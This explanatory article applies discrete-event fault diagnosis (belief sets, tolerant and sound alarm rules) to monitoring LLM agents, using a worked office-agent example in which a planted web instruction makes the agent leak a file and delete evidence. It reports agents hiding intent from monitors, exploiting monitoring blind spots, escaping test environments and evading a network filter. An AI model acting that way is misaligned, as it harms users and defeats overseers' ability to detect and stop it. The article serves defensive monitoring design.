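# Tolerant and sound diagnosers: detecting faults in running AI agents from what can be observed

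## What a diagnoser outside the agent can see

A diagnoser is a program that monitors a running system from outside and infers from observable events whether a fault has occurred. It uses a model of the system to track every state the system could be in, given what it has observed so far. These states often include both healthy and faulty ones, so the designer has to choose when the diagnoser should raise an alarm. A tolerant diagnoser raises an alarm only when no healthy state is possible, while a sound diagnoser raises one as soon as a faulty state is possible.

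Engineers developed fault diagnosis in the 1990s for discrete-event systems, which jump from one state to another when an event occurs, as a heating plant does when a valve opens or a pump stops. In his university lecture notes, *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) traces diagnosis to the researchers who study such systems, and the earliest work he cites on it dates from 1995. Bollig includes the fault in the model even though the observer cannot see it, because a fault can change what the system does afterwards. In one of his examples, a healthy system emits the signal p forever. An error may occur at any step, and at that moment the observer sees only another p. One more p follows, and then the system emits only r. The observer never sees the error but can infer it from the first r.

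### The agent and its records

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) with tools attached. The model only generates text. When the text contains a request to run a command or open a web page, a separate program called the harness carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then generates the next step. This loop can repeat many times without a person looking at it.

Each turn of the loop leaves records. The harness can log every tool call with its arguments and result. The operating system records file changes and the processes that made them, and the network records requests to outside servers. The agent also writes messages to its user or to other agents. In *Agent System Operations*, a survey of how to run and repair agents, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) report an experiment in which they collected messages, tool calls, tool results, errors and snapshots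 of the system's state.

How much a diagnoser sees depends on where the records come from. According to Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* (2026), the security company Sysdig counts about seven processes in the kernel, the core of the operating system, for each action in an agent's own log. This is a vendor's figure from early use of its own product, but it is plausible because a single command to build software starts many others.

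Even a complete log can look normal while the agent does the wrong thing. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that has to move a medical appointment and must keep the old slot until a new one is confirmed. The agent cancels the old slot too early and then finds no new one. Every tool call returns a success code, so a conventional log checker may flag nothing, but a diagnoser could catch the fault because the calls are visibly in the wrong order. In their other case, an agent that handles expense claims classifies a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and pays for it. The claim follows exactly the same path through the system as a proper one, so a diagnoser cannot detect the fault unless it also reads the text of the receipt. Somebody therefore has to decide what counts as an observable event before the diagnoser runs.

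### Beside the agent or in its path

An in-band monitoring program sits between the agent and its actions and can block them. An out-of-band program runs beside the agent and reads its records without blocking anything.

Sysdig's product works in-band. It checks each action against the company's policy, then allows it, blocks it or holds it until a user approves, and it kills the process if a forbidden action gets past. Google designed Agent Anomaly Detection to work out-of-band. Pogorelec (2026) reported on the service in September in *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, it reads logs and execution traces asynchronously, so it adds no delay to the agent's work. Statistical detectors that need little compute scan the traffic, a slower analysis examines the sessions they flag, and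 a final layer examines individual tool calls. The service cannot enrol an agent that produces no logs or traces.

In-band checkers and out-of-band diagnosers have different evidence. An in-band checker sees a proposed action and all its arguments before the agent carries it out, but it must decide within the time the agent can wait, without seeing what follows. An out-of-band diagnoser can wait for several more events and evaluate them together. How long it can wait depends on the harm, since an alarm is most useful while someone can still stop or reverse what the agent is doing.

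Wang and colleagues measured the effect of catching faults late. They built 32 small tasks, such as updating a customer's order, ran each three times and deliberately corrupted one decision in the faulty runs. Every update left a permanent audit entry, so a wrong update counted as unsafe even if the agent corrected it later. With no intervention, 25% of the runs ended in the correct final state and 50% were safe. When the agent could repair its work after a failed final check, 99% ended correctly, but the share of safe runs stayed at 50% because the repairs could not remove the audit entries. Interrupting the agent during the run, as soon as a monitor was confident of an anomaly, raised that share to 87.5%. In the remaining failures, a harmful action became irreversible before the next check. The benchmark is small and its faults are artificial, so the percentages will not carry over to working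 systems.

For this reason, an out-of-band diagnoser cannot replace a block on the most dangerous actions. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* includes financial transfers, deletions and sent messages among irreversible actions, and recommends layers of control before an action, during it and across several steps. A diagnoser belongs mainly to the layer that looks across steps, where there may be a fault even if no single action looks wrong.

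The two designs also tend to fail in opposite ways. CNCF (2026), the foundation behind much open-source cloud software, advises that an agent should never wait for its trace to reach the logging server. If the server is down, the agent keeps working and the company loses records. OpenAI did the opposite with Control Room, a service that can halt any job in its research environment. The software that runs OpenAI's models must get permission from Control Room before it answers a request, and according to Clubic's *OpenAI dévoile Control Room pour surveiller ses tests d’IA*, OpenAI rejects every request to its research models while the service is down. An out-of-band diagnoser lets the agent keep running through an outage, but must then allow for gaps in what it reads.

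### The agent's account of itself

The record includes the agent's own written account of its plan, its reasons and what it has done, which can be very informative. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes using one LLM to read the written reasoning of another. This caught the second model subverting tests in coding tasks, often because it had stated its intent outright. But when the researchers trained a model with a penalty for such thoughts, most of the misbehaviour continued and the model hid its intent. The paper recommends leaving the reasoning free of such pressure so that it stays useful for monitoring. An outside diagnoser cannot check from the log whether a developer followed that advice.

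An agent's records can be wrong even when nothing has taught the model to conceal anything. Wang and colleagues point out that ordinary software writes its logs by fixed rules, whereas an agent's records may pass through an LLM, which can make mistakes. Attackers are another problem. In a prompt injection, they plant an instruction in text that the agent will read, and the agent follows it as if it came from the user. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, describe a web page whose hidden text directed Perplexity's Comet agent to go to the user's banking site and extract login details. An instruction that can redirect an agent's actions can presumably also control what it reports.

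An agent may also be able to interfere with the records. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, each sent a researcher to OpenAI in the summer of 2026 to test its internal monitoring. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports that they found an exploit agents could have used to hide hundreds of their recent actions from monitoring. OpenAI has told them that it has since patched the vulnerabilities in its production safeguards, but they have not verified this.

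A diagnoser should therefore rely on records from the harness, the operating system and the network, because the agent does not write them. Its designer can still include the agent's statements as additional events. The diagnoser's model must then allow the same statement to occur in both healthy and faulty states, since an agent can say "the user approved this" whether or not the user did.

### Monitoring in practice in 2026

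Srikumar and Nguyen argued in July 2026 that there was not yet any mature infrastructure for monitoring agents in real time at the volume companies were deploying them. Meanwhile, the share of agents' tools that act directly, by editing files, running code or making payments, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

OpenAI's internal monitoring system is among the largest in operation. The company told SecurityBrief New Zealand that it had monitored tens of millions of coding runs over five months. It reported about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate internal tests, and no real case at the highest level. It also said the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, but this comparison can't show how often both employees and the monitor missed a fault. The monitor also didn't cover all activity. METR estimated that between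 75% and 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* adds that this estimate comes from a review of the system as it stood on and before 21 July, and that OpenAI was already expanding the system.

Real incidents tested these systems that summer. In July, nearly 700 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In early September, The Next Web counted the known cases in which OpenAI or Anthropic agents had broken out of their test environments. Automated detection had found none of them. They were found through manual audits, including an audit of 141,006 evaluation runs at Anthropic, or by outside researchers using a search engine. Later that month, an OpenAI agent in training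 got around a network filter by disguising questions to an outside chatbot as address lookups. This time an alert reached staff within fifteen minutes, but they took another two and a half hours to stop the experiment.

OpenAI built Control Room to shorten that last step. A stop order from an engineer or the automatic monitor cuts a job off from all further model output within 35 seconds. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains that the 35 seconds start when the order arrives, so they don't include the time needed to detect a fault and decide to stop the job. OpenAI has published no independent test of the mechanism and no count of the jobs it stopped on a false alert.

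Monitoring on this scale takes a lot of computing power. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports the company's own estimate that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the runs being monitored. Reading the records afterwards can also be expensive. OpenAI went through more than 7 billion logs to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and experts consulted by Fortune (2026) estimated that the computing cost between $4 million and $15 million. Running a lighter check first can greatly reduce the computation needed. Srikumar and Nguyen cite Anthropic's filters for policy violations in model output, whose overhead dropped from 23% to about 1% once Anthropic ran the more intensive analysis only on the small share of traffic that a lighter check had flagged.

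Most companies are far behind the laboratories. In a January Cloud Security Alliance survey of 418 IT and security professionals, reported in PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents*, 11% said their organizations automatically block agents that go beyond their task. Another 38% hold the action until someone approves it, and 24% only record it.

The products on sale judge an agent in several ways. Sysdig compares actions with a written policy. CrowdStrike, another security company, learns the normal behaviour of an agent and its owner and flags departures from it, even when the agent breaks no rule, according to DQ Channels' *CrowdStrike Agentic SOC brings rogue AI under control*. OpenAI has a second model read what the agents do. A diagnoser of the kind developed in the 1990s starts instead from an explicit list of the situations an agent can be in. That list takes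 work to write, but if it is right, one can prove what an alarm or its absence means.

### States, events and faults

A state model is a finite description of the states an agent system can be in and the events that move it between them. An event is observable if it leaves a record that the diagnoser can read, and hidden otherwise. A fault is an event that takes the system from healthy behaviour into a faulty state, and in the basic theory a run that has become faulty stays faulty. The diagnoser gives a false alarm if it raises an alarm while the run is healthy, and it misses a fault if it raises no alarm after one has occurred. The model describes a single running copy of an agent, so handling conditions that must hold across a fleet of copies requires more than this model.

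The states in a state model of an agent represent situations that matter to the operator, such as the agent having read text from outside the company. The model does not list the internal states of the large language model, which nobody can write down as a short list. Bollig distinguishes white-box models, which match the implementation accurately, from gray-box models, which abstract from it or deliberately hide parts of it. A state model of an agent is the second kind.

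The following model of an office agent has six states. The agent reads web pages and e-mails for its user and can send files to outsiders. It starts in state C.

| State | Meaning | Condition | Observable events | Hidden events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | no outside text read | healthy | fetch, to E | none |
| E | outside text read | healthy | reply, to C | to A; to D |
| A | user approved an outside send in an unlogged channel | healthy | send, to S | none |
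| S | sent with approval | healthy | receipt, stays in S | none |
| D | following an instruction planted in the text | faulty | send, to L | none |
| L | sent without approval | faulty | wipe, stays in L | none |

In C the agent works only with text from its user and the company. When it fetches a web page or an outside e-mail, the harness logs the fetch and the agent moves to E. Usually the agent then answers the user, which ends the task. The harness clears the outside text from the agent's working memory, and the agent returns to C. It can repeat this loop any number of times.

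Two other things can happen in E, and neither adds a line to the log. The user may approve sending a file to an outsider through a channel the company doesn't record, such as a phone call with the agent. That moves the agent to A, which is healthy. Or the agent may begin to follow an attacker's instruction in the fetched text, which is the fault and moves the agent to D. Bollig's observer counts time steps, so it gains some information even from a step in which it sees nothing, but the office agent's diagnoser has no such clock and gains none from a hidden event.

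In state A, the agent sends the file and moves to state S, where the recipient's server returns one or more receipts. In state D, it also sends a file and the log entry looks the same, but the agent moves to state L. There it deletes files to hide what it did, as the planted text told it to, and the operating system records each deletion as a wipe. No event leads from D or L back to a healthy state.

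The model is simpler than any real agent. An agent in A could fail to send the file, and an attacker could arrange for a receipt. The log entry for a send would normally include the recipient's address, which might reveal the attacker, but the model treats all sends alike so that the entry doesn't show whether the user approved the send. An in-band checker with only these records would have to decide at the send, risking a false alarm if the user had approved it or a missed fault if the agent was acting on the planted text. A diagnoser beside the agent can wait for the next record, a receipt or a wipe, which shows whether the user had approved the send, though in the case of a wipe the file has already left the company.

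## Computing the set of possible states

Until a receipt or a wipe appears, the diagnoser has to store the set of states the office agent could be in, called the belief set. It updates this set with each new record and can then discard the record.

### The update rule

Before any record arrives, the diagnoser takes the initial states of the model and adds every state that the system can reach from them through hidden events alone. When a record arrives, it updates the set in three steps:

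1. It keeps the states in which the model allows the observed event and drops the others.
2. It moves each remaining state along that event. If the event can lead from one state to several, it keeps all of them.
3. It adds every state that the system can reach from the new ones through hidden events alone.

The same rule as a formula is:

B₀ = H(I)

Bₖ₊₁ = H({ t : s –e→ t for some s in Bₖ })

Here I is the set of initial states, and Bₖ is the belief set after k records. The event in the newest record is e, and s –e→ t means that e can take the system from state s to state t. For any set of states X, H(X) contains the states in X and every state the system can reach from them through hidden events. The formula needs no separate symbol for the first step, because a state that doesn't allow e has no transition marked e and so adds nothing to the new set.

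Bollig proves that this kind of update is exact, meaning that a state is in the belief set if and only if some run of the model produces the observations and ends in that state. The proof is by induction on the number of records. If the belief set Bₖ is correct after k records, then any run that produces the first k + 1 records is in some state in Bₖ just before the last one. The update moves that state along the event, so the new set includes the state where the run ends. The update also adds a state only by extending a run that already fits the records, so every state in the new set is possible.

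### The office agent's belief sets

No hidden event can move the office agent out of its initial state, C, so the first belief set is {C}. When a fetch appears in the log, the agent has moved to E, and hidden events may then have moved it to A or D, so the belief set becomes {E, A, D}.

If the next record is a reply, the agent must have been in E, because neither A nor D allows a reply. The belief set is {C} again, as it was at the start. If the next record is a send, the agent was in A or D, and the belief set becomes {S, L}. A receipt then reduces it to {S}, and a wipe reduces it to {L}. To tell whether S or L is more likely, the diagnoser would also need probabilities.

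If a wipe directly follows the fetch instead, the first step of the update removes E, A and D, because none of these states allows a wipe. The belief set is then empty, and it stays empty whatever comes next, because later updates have no states to start from.

An empty belief set means that no run of the model fits the records, but it doesn't prove that the agent is faulty. The model may leave out something the agent does in normal work, such as deleting a temporary file, or the log may have lost the line for a send. *A More General Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Grastien, Haslum and Thiébaux, 2023) assumes that the model is complete, meaning that it allows every behaviour the real system can show. If the belief set becomes empty, either this assumption is false or the records are wrong, and a diagnoser can report that as a separate verdict.

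A diagnoser can sometimes work out what went wrong. Grastien and colleagues give an example from an employment database, in which a worker starts a job, leaves it, converts the job he has left to another type of contract and then leaves it again. No valid employment history fits these entries, so the diagnoser looks for the smallest corrections that would make the sequence possible. It could change the conversion into a new start with the same employer, or delete the first departure and alter the contract details in the two entries after it. It can't tell from the data which correction is right, so it has to return all the minimal ones and let a person choose.

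### The diagnoser automaton

Every state in the office agent's model is either healthy or faulty, so the belief set shows directly whether a fault is possible. Many models lack this property. If an agent could leak a file and then return to ordinary work, a model that described only its current activity would put it back in C, and C would no longer show whether a leak had occurred.

Sampath and four colleagues solved this in 1995 by attaching fault labels to the states. Their diagnoser automaton also contains every belief set the diagnoser could need, computed before the system starts. *Active Fault Isolation for Discrete Event Systems* (2023) reviews such a construction. The designer first builds a small label automaton that starts at N, for normal, and moves to a label such as F₁ when a fault of the first type occurs. The designer then runs it in parallel with the system model, so that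 each state becomes a pair of a model state and a label. An agent doing ordinary work would be in (C, N) if it had never leaked anything and in (C, F₁) if it had. With k types of fault, a model of n states grows to at most n × (k + 1) pairs.

The last step is to compute the belief sets of the enlarged model. The designer applies the update rule to the first belief set for each observable event, then does the same with every new set until no more appear. This procedure is the subset construction, and *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (2019) calls its result the observer. The office agent needs no extra labels, and its automaton has five belief sets besides the empty one. In the table below, a dash stands for the empty set.

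| Belief set | Condition | fetch | reply | send | receipt | wipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {C} | healthy | {E, A, D} | – | – | – | – |
| {E, A, D} | healthy or faulty | – | {C} | {S, L} | – | – |
| {S, L} | healthy or faulty | – | – | – | {S} | {L} |
| {S} | healthy | – | – | – | {S} | – |
| {L} | faulty | – | – | – | – | {L} |

While the agent runs, the diagnoser only has to look up one cell of this table for each record. The designer can also study the table before deployment, for example to find every belief set that mixes healthy and faulty states.

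Labels can hold more than "normal" or "faulty". Lamperti, Trerotola and colleagues (2023) write in *Sequence-Oriented Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems* that most diagnosers give the set of faults that may have occurred. They argue that a set leaves out too much, because it doesn't show the order of the faults or whether one happened twice. In their example, a set-based diagnoser reports that either faults a and b or faults b and c have occurred. A diagnoser that keeps sequences reports that b came first and last, with either three occurrences of a or a single c in between. The extra detail helps with repairs, but tracking it takes more computation, because a fault can recur without limit and the number of possible sequences may be infinite. Deciding whether to raise an alarm only requires labeling each possible state as normal or faulty.

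### The cost of computing belief sets

A model with n states has 2ⁿ possible sets of states, since each state is either in a set or not. The office agent's model has six states and therefore 64 possible sets, but its diagnoser uses only the five in the table and the empty set. The construction skips sets that no log can produce, so the automaton often has far fewer than 2ⁿ states.

The diagnoser automaton can still become very large. For example, any page an agent fetches might contain a planted instruction to work normally for nineteen more actions and then delete files. A deletion fits the model only if the agent fetched a page exactly twenty actions earlier, so the diagnoser has to record which of the last twenty actions were fetches. The model needs 22 states: one for ordinary work, twenty for the waiting period and one for the time after the deletion. Its diagnoser automaton has more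 than a million belief sets, because there are 2²⁰ possible patterns of fetches and other actions.

A diagnoser that updates its belief set online, while the agent runs, stores only the current set, which takes 22 bits in this example, one for each state. Each update examines at most n states and the transitions that leave them, because the search through hidden events can mark the states it has visited and skip them afterwards. According to *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems*, the complexity of one online update is polynomial in the size of the model, whereas the full observer can be exponentially large. Online updating is the obvious choice for a single agent with a small model, because the agent's LLM usually takes seconds to generate a step, and a computer can update a set of six or even several thousand states in a fraction of that time.

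The number of states, n, can grow very quickly because a model is usually built from several yes/no variables, such as whether the agent has read outside text or holds a password, and each combination of values is a state. Six such variables give 64 states and up to 2⁶⁴ belief sets, about 18 quintillion. Su and Grastien, in *Diagnosis of Discrete Event Systems by Independent Windows*, therefore describe the number of belief sets as doubly exponential in the number of variables. The number of states also grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with six states each have about 60 million combined states, and even one online update could touch a large share of them. For this reason, Su and Grastien consider explicit online updating impractical for many real-world problems.

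*A spectrum of symbolic on-line diagnosis approaches* (Schumann, Pencolé and Thiébaux, 2007) explains that computing everything in advance takes too much memory, while computing everything online takes too much time. It presents a range of methods between these extremes, which differ in how much they compute in advance.

### Formulas in place of lists

Schumann and colleagues also reduce the computation by representing sets of states as formulas. If a model has twenty yes/no variables, the agent has read outside text in 524,288 of the possible states, but the formula "outside text read = yes" describes exactly those states. The model's transitions are formulas too, so the diagnoser can update all the states in the belief set at once by combining the set's formula with the formula for the observed event.

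A common way to store such formulas is a binary decision diagram, a graph that tests one variable at a time and branches according to the answer. When two branches continue in the same way, the diagram stores the shared part only once. This works well when the states in a set have something simple in common, as in the example above, but badly otherwise. Su and Grastien point out that the diagrams can also grow exponentially. In the experiments by Schumann and colleagues, the symbolic methods did better than versions of the same methods that listed every state.

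A diagnoser can also use formulas to handle infinitely many states. Suppose an agent may spend up to 100 euros. It has already paid 30, and the next log entry is damaged, so the diagnoser knows only that the second payment was between 10 and 50 euros. It can record that the total lies between 40 and 80 instead of listing every possible total. Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez (2022), in *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions*, treat monitoring as solving such formulas again whenever a new observation arrives. In general, the diagnoser has to keep more and more formulas as the run goes on. For some types of data, including yes/no values and linear equations, they found ways to discard old formulas so that memory use stays constant and no conclusions are lost. In the spending example, the diagnoser can forget the separate payments and keep only the range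 of the total.

Time raises the same problem, because a clock can show infinitely many values. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) presents an online algorithm that works with zones, which are sets of clock values defined by a few inequalities. If the office agent's diagnoser had a clock and could assume that every receipt arrives within a minute, it could rule out state S after a minute without a receipt. Making the algorithm scale better remains a goal, especially when the assumptions about the system take the form of several linked automata.

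### Computing only what the run needs

Building the diagnoser automaton gradually also saves work. The diagnoser computes the result for each combination of belief set and event when it first occurs, then stores it for reuse. With an office agent that only fetches pages and replies, the diagnoser would reach {C} and {E, A, D} but not the other three sets. In the example with the delayed deletion, a run of 500 events can reach at most 501 of the million or so belief sets.

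Lamperti and colleagues compared three versions of their diagnoser. The "blind" one prepares nothing in advance, the "greedy" one compiles everything before the run, and the "lazy" one compiles parts as needed. They found the blind and greedy versions impractical even for systems with a few components, and concluded that only the lazy version might be usable in realistic applications. But their diagnosers compute sequences of faults, which is harder than computing a plain belief set, so the result doesn't show that a blind diagnoser would be too slow for a small agent model.

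When a system has many parts, the designer may be able to avoid building the combined model. Pencolé and Cordier (2004) diagnosed such systems by divide and conquer, and used their method to monitor a real telecommunication network. A comparable diagnoser for ten agents could track each agent separately and then combine the results, discarding combinations in which the agents' histories contradict each other. This saves the most computation when the agents rarely interact, because frequent messages between them move much of the work to the combining step.

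Grastien and colleagues avoid computing a belief set altogether. They give the model and the records to a solver, a general program for logical problems, and ask whether any run with certain properties fits the records. To decide whether to raise an alarm, they only need to ask whether any healthy run fits and whether any faulty run does. To find out which faults have occurred, the solver can start with the simplest hypothesis, that there was no fault, and try more complicated ones only if that fails. When a hypothesis fails, the solver can often rule out many related ones at once. In tests on two real-world problems, this approach outperformed algorithms designed for discrete-event systems and solved cases that those algorithms could not. The disadvantage for a long-running agent is that the solver has to process the whole history each time, and that history keeps growing.

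### Belief sets that are too large or too small

If the exact belief set takes too much computation, a diagnoser can use an approximate one. An approximation from above contains every state in the exact set and possibly some others, while an approximation from below leaves out some possible states.

An approximation from above still contains every state in the exact set after each new record, because the update treats each state separately, so the extra states can't remove any others. If every state in the larger set is faulty, so is every state in the exact set. A tolerant diagnoser therefore gives no additional false alarms, but it may raise an alarm later or miss the fault, because one of the extra states may be healthy. A sound diagnoser still catches every fault it would have caught with the exact set, but it may give more false alarms.

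A larger set is useful for starting a diagnoser in the middle of a run, when nobody knows which state the system is in. *Fault Diagnosis in Discrete-Event Systems* describes a framework that allows this. The diagnoser can begin with all the states of the model. For the office agent, one record is then enough to catch up. A fetch gives {E, A, D} and a send gives {S, L}, the same sets that a diagnoser watching from the beginning would have. Other models need more records, and in some the diagnoser never recovers the information it missed.

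Su and Grastien divide the log into windows of a fixed length and deliberately restart their diagnoser at the beginning of each one, treating every state the system can ever reach as possible. The diagnoser reports a fault if at least one window contains records that no healthy run could produce. This limits the number of belief sets regardless of the size of the model. With b kinds of observable event and windows of k records, there are at most 1 + b + b² + … + bᵏ belief sets. The office agent has five kinds of observable event, so windows of four records would need at most 781 belief sets even if its model had thousands of states.

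However, a window boundary can separate two records that reveal a fault only together. Su and Grastien show this with a small system that emits the signals a, b and c. The exact diagnoser recognises a fault in the sequence b, a, b, a, c, c, c, c. Two windows of four split the sequence into b, a, b, a and c, c, c, c, and a healthy run could have produced each half. In all their examples, the windows that reveal a fault contain an a followed directly by a c, and here the boundary falls between the two. A second series of windows that overlap the first solves the problem, because one of them contains b, a, c, c.

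A designer can check in advance whether a window method will still find every fault. Su and Grastien build a modified model that counts the records in the current window. At the end of the window, this model may jump to any state that has the same condition, healthy or faulty, as the current one. The model therefore loses exactly as much information as the window method does, so the designer can apply to it the usual tests for whether an exact diagnoser would find the fault. For their small system, the tests show that separate windows of two or more records may never find the fault, while overlapping windows always find it eventually.

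Windows can also hide a gap in the model. If a boundary falls between the office agent's fetch and an immediate wipe, the second window starts with all six states and the wipe reduces them to {L}. The diagnoser therefore reports that the agent is faulty. The exact belief set, however, is empty, which shows only that the records don't fit the model.

An approximation from below is more dangerous. A designer might save memory by keeping only the most likely states, and after a fetch might drop A because users seldom approve a send by phone. The diagnoser then has {E, D}, and a send changes this to {L}. Even a tolerant diagnoser would raise an alarm, although the user may have approved the send. If the designer instead drops D because attacks are rare, the send leads to {S}, and a sound diagnoser raises no alarm. When a wipe follows, the belief set becomes empty, so the diagnoser reports that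 the records don't fit the model, even though the model includes this attack.

A search that returns only the simplest explanation has a similar effect. After a fetch and a send, the simplest explanation is that no fault has occurred. That is enough for a tolerant diagnoser, which raises no alarm if any fault-free run fits the observations. A sound diagnoser must also check whether a faulty run fits them.

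## When to raise the alarm: the tolerant and the sound rule

After a fetch and a send, the office agent is either in S, having sent a file with its user's approval, or in L, having leaked one. The records don't show which, but the diagnoser still has to decide whether to raise an alarm. With B for the belief set, the two rules are:

- Tolerant rule: raise the alarm if B is not empty and every state in B is faulty.
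- Sound rule: raise the alarm if at least one state in B is faulty.

If every state in B is healthy, neither rule raises an alarm, and if every state is faulty, both do. They differ only when B contains both kinds of state, as {S, L} does. In that case, the sound diagnoser raises an alarm and the tolerant one does not.

### The two guarantees

Both rules require the system's true state to be in the belief set at all times. The update rule ensures this if the model allows everything the system does and the log contains every observable event in the right order.

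The tolerant rule then gives no false alarms. When it raises an alarm, every state in B is faulty. The true state is in B, so it is faulty.

The sound rule misses no faults. Once a fault occurs, the run stays faulty, so its true state is faulty. B contains that state, so it contains at least one faulty state and the rule raises an alarm.

In *Formal Design of Asynchronous Fault Detection and Identification Components*, Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues (2015) prove the premise by induction on the number of records and derive the tolerant guarantee from it in the same way. They developed their method for fault detectors on spacecraft, where an alarm starts a recovery procedure without outside help.

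No diagnoser can do better than these rules with the same model and records. Suppose B is mixed, meaning it contains both a healthy state and a faulty one. Because the belief set is exact, these records can come from either a healthy run or a faulty one. A diagnoser that works only from the records must treat both runs alike. If it raises an alarm, the alarm is false in the healthy run, and if it doesn't, it misses the fault in the faulty run. A diagnoser that never gives a false alarm must therefore stay silent on every mixed set, and one that never misses a fault must raise an alarm on all of them. Better records or a more precise model can make mixed sets rarer.

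### The rules applied to the office agent

The table shows three runs of the office agent. In the first, the agent reads a web page and answers its user. In the second, the user gives approval by phone for a send. In the third, the agent follows a planted instruction, which is the fault. The approval and the fault both happen after the fetch, and neither is recorded.

| Run | Record | Belief set | Tolerant rule | Sound rule |
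|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task | fetch | {E, A, D} | silent | alarm |
| | reply | {C} | silent | alarm withdrawn |
| Approved send | fetch | {E, A, D} | silent | alarm |
| | send | {S, L} | silent | alarm |
| | receipt | {S} | silent | alarm withdrawn |
| Attack | fetch | {E, A, D} | silent | alarm |
| | send | {S, L} | silent | alarm |
| | wipe | {L} | alarm | alarm |

In the attack, the sound diagnoser raises its alarm before the file leaves the company. The tolerant diagnoser does so only at the wipe, the second record after the fault, by which time the file has gone. But the sound diagnoser also gives a false alarm in both healthy runs. If the agent handles 200 tasks with outside text in a day and nobody attacks it, the operator receives 200 false alarms. The operator learns little more from the alarm at the fetch than that the agent has read something from outside.

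Many of these alarms are raised because a hidden event might happen between the latest record and the next one. Immediately after a fetch, the agent is certainly in E, and the belief set includes A and D only because a hidden event could follow at any moment. The diagnoser of Bozzano and colleagues instead stores only the states that are possible at the moment of the record, and adds the effects of hidden events when the next record arrives. After a fetch, its set for the office agent would be {E}, so a sound rule applied to this set would first raise an alarm at the send. That removes every false alarm from ordinary tasks, though not the one in the approved run. The guarantee is weaker, because the rule still catches every fault that occurred before the latest record but may miss one that has occurred since. For the office agent, the alarm comes one record later, when the file has already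 been sent.

The tolerant rule gives the same alarms with either kind of set. Hidden events can lead from a faulty state only to other faulty states, so if every state in the set was faulty at the moment of the record, any state they lead to afterwards is faulty too.

A tolerant diagnoser raises an alarm only when a fault is certain, so it never withdraws one as long as the records fit the model. A sound diagnoser raises an alarm when a fault is possible and can withdraw it if a later record rules out every faulty state. *Provably Accurate Verdictors* (Köhl, 2024) illustrates the difference with a coffee machine whose pump may fail without a record. If a customer requests coffee twice in a row and nothing comes out in between, the pump has certainly failed, and no later record can change that. The list of certain faults can therefore only grow, while the list of possible situations can also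 shrink. The machine is certainly working at the start, but after one request the pump may have failed or a short circuit may have occurred, and the next record can exclude these possibilities.

A permanent alarm can't signal new faults after someone has repaired the system. Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification with Partial Observability and Resets*, describe monitors that an operator can reset. After a reset, the monitor still uses earlier records to infer the system's present state, but it evaluates the property only from that point on. This would suit an agent that leaked a file last week and has since returned to ordinary work, because the operator wants to know about new leaks.

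### Alarms that never stop

A sound diagnoser can become useless if a fault can occur unobserved at the start. Suppose an attacker could alter the office agent's instructions before its first task without leaving a record, and the altered agent could imitate all its normal work. The designer models this with a faulty state T, which the agent can reach from C through a hidden event. T allows every observable event, and each leads back to T.

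The first belief set is now {C, T}, so the sound diagnoser raises an alarm before the agent has done anything. It never withdraws the alarm, because no record can remove T from the set. The diagnoser still misses no fault, but an alarm that is always on conveys no information. Köhl notes more generally that a program which always returns its least specific verdict is never wrong but has no practical use.

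The tolerant rule has the opposite weakness. If the altered agent only fetches pages and replies, the belief set always contains a healthy state as well as T, so the tolerant diagnoser never raises an alarm. Bozzano and colleagues mention a light bulb as the classic case. A burnt-out bulb looks like any other until someone tries to switch it on. A tolerant diagnoser has to wait for that attempt, while a sound one raises an alarm whenever the lamp has been off long enough for the bulb to have failed unnoticed.

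The remedy is usually to add another observable event. If the harness recorded a fingerprint of the agent's instructions at the start of each task, an altered agent would leave a different record from a normal one, and the first record would remove either C or T from the belief set. Bozzano and colleagues recommend checking before deployment that the model has at least one run in which the alarm goes on and one in which it is off at some point, because an alarm that is never on or always on is useless under either rule.

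### When no state is left

The tolerant rule requires the belief set B to be non-empty. Without this condition, an empty set would trigger the alarm, because "every state in B is faulty" is vacuously true when B contains no states. The sound rule raises no alarm for an empty set, because "at least one state in B is faulty" is then false.

An empty belief set can easily cause a programming error, because Python's `all` returns True for an empty list, while `any` returns False. When a wipe directly follows the office agent's fetch and empties the belief set, a careless version of the tolerant diagnoser would report a certain fault. With the same carelessness, the sound diagnoser would raise an alarm at the fetch and withdraw it at the wipe, as if the wipe had shown that the agent was healthy.

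Neither answer is justified when the set is empty, because the premise behind both guarantees has failed. The diagnoser should instead report unmodelled behaviour as a separate verdict. The monitors in Tian's *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Finite- and Infinite-State Systems* (2022) do this by returning one of four verdicts: true, false, inconclusive or out-of-model. Tian adds the fourth because a complex system may behave differently from its model, which he therefore calls an assumption. Köhl's general algorithm similarly returns "undefined" when no run fits the records.

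A diagnoser for the office agent can use the same four cases:

| Belief set | Verdict | Tolerant alarm | Sound alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| not empty, all states healthy | healthy | no | no |
| healthy and faulty states | uncertain | no | yes |
| not empty, all states faulty | faulty | yes | yes |
| empty | unmodelled behaviour | neither rule applies | neither rule applies |

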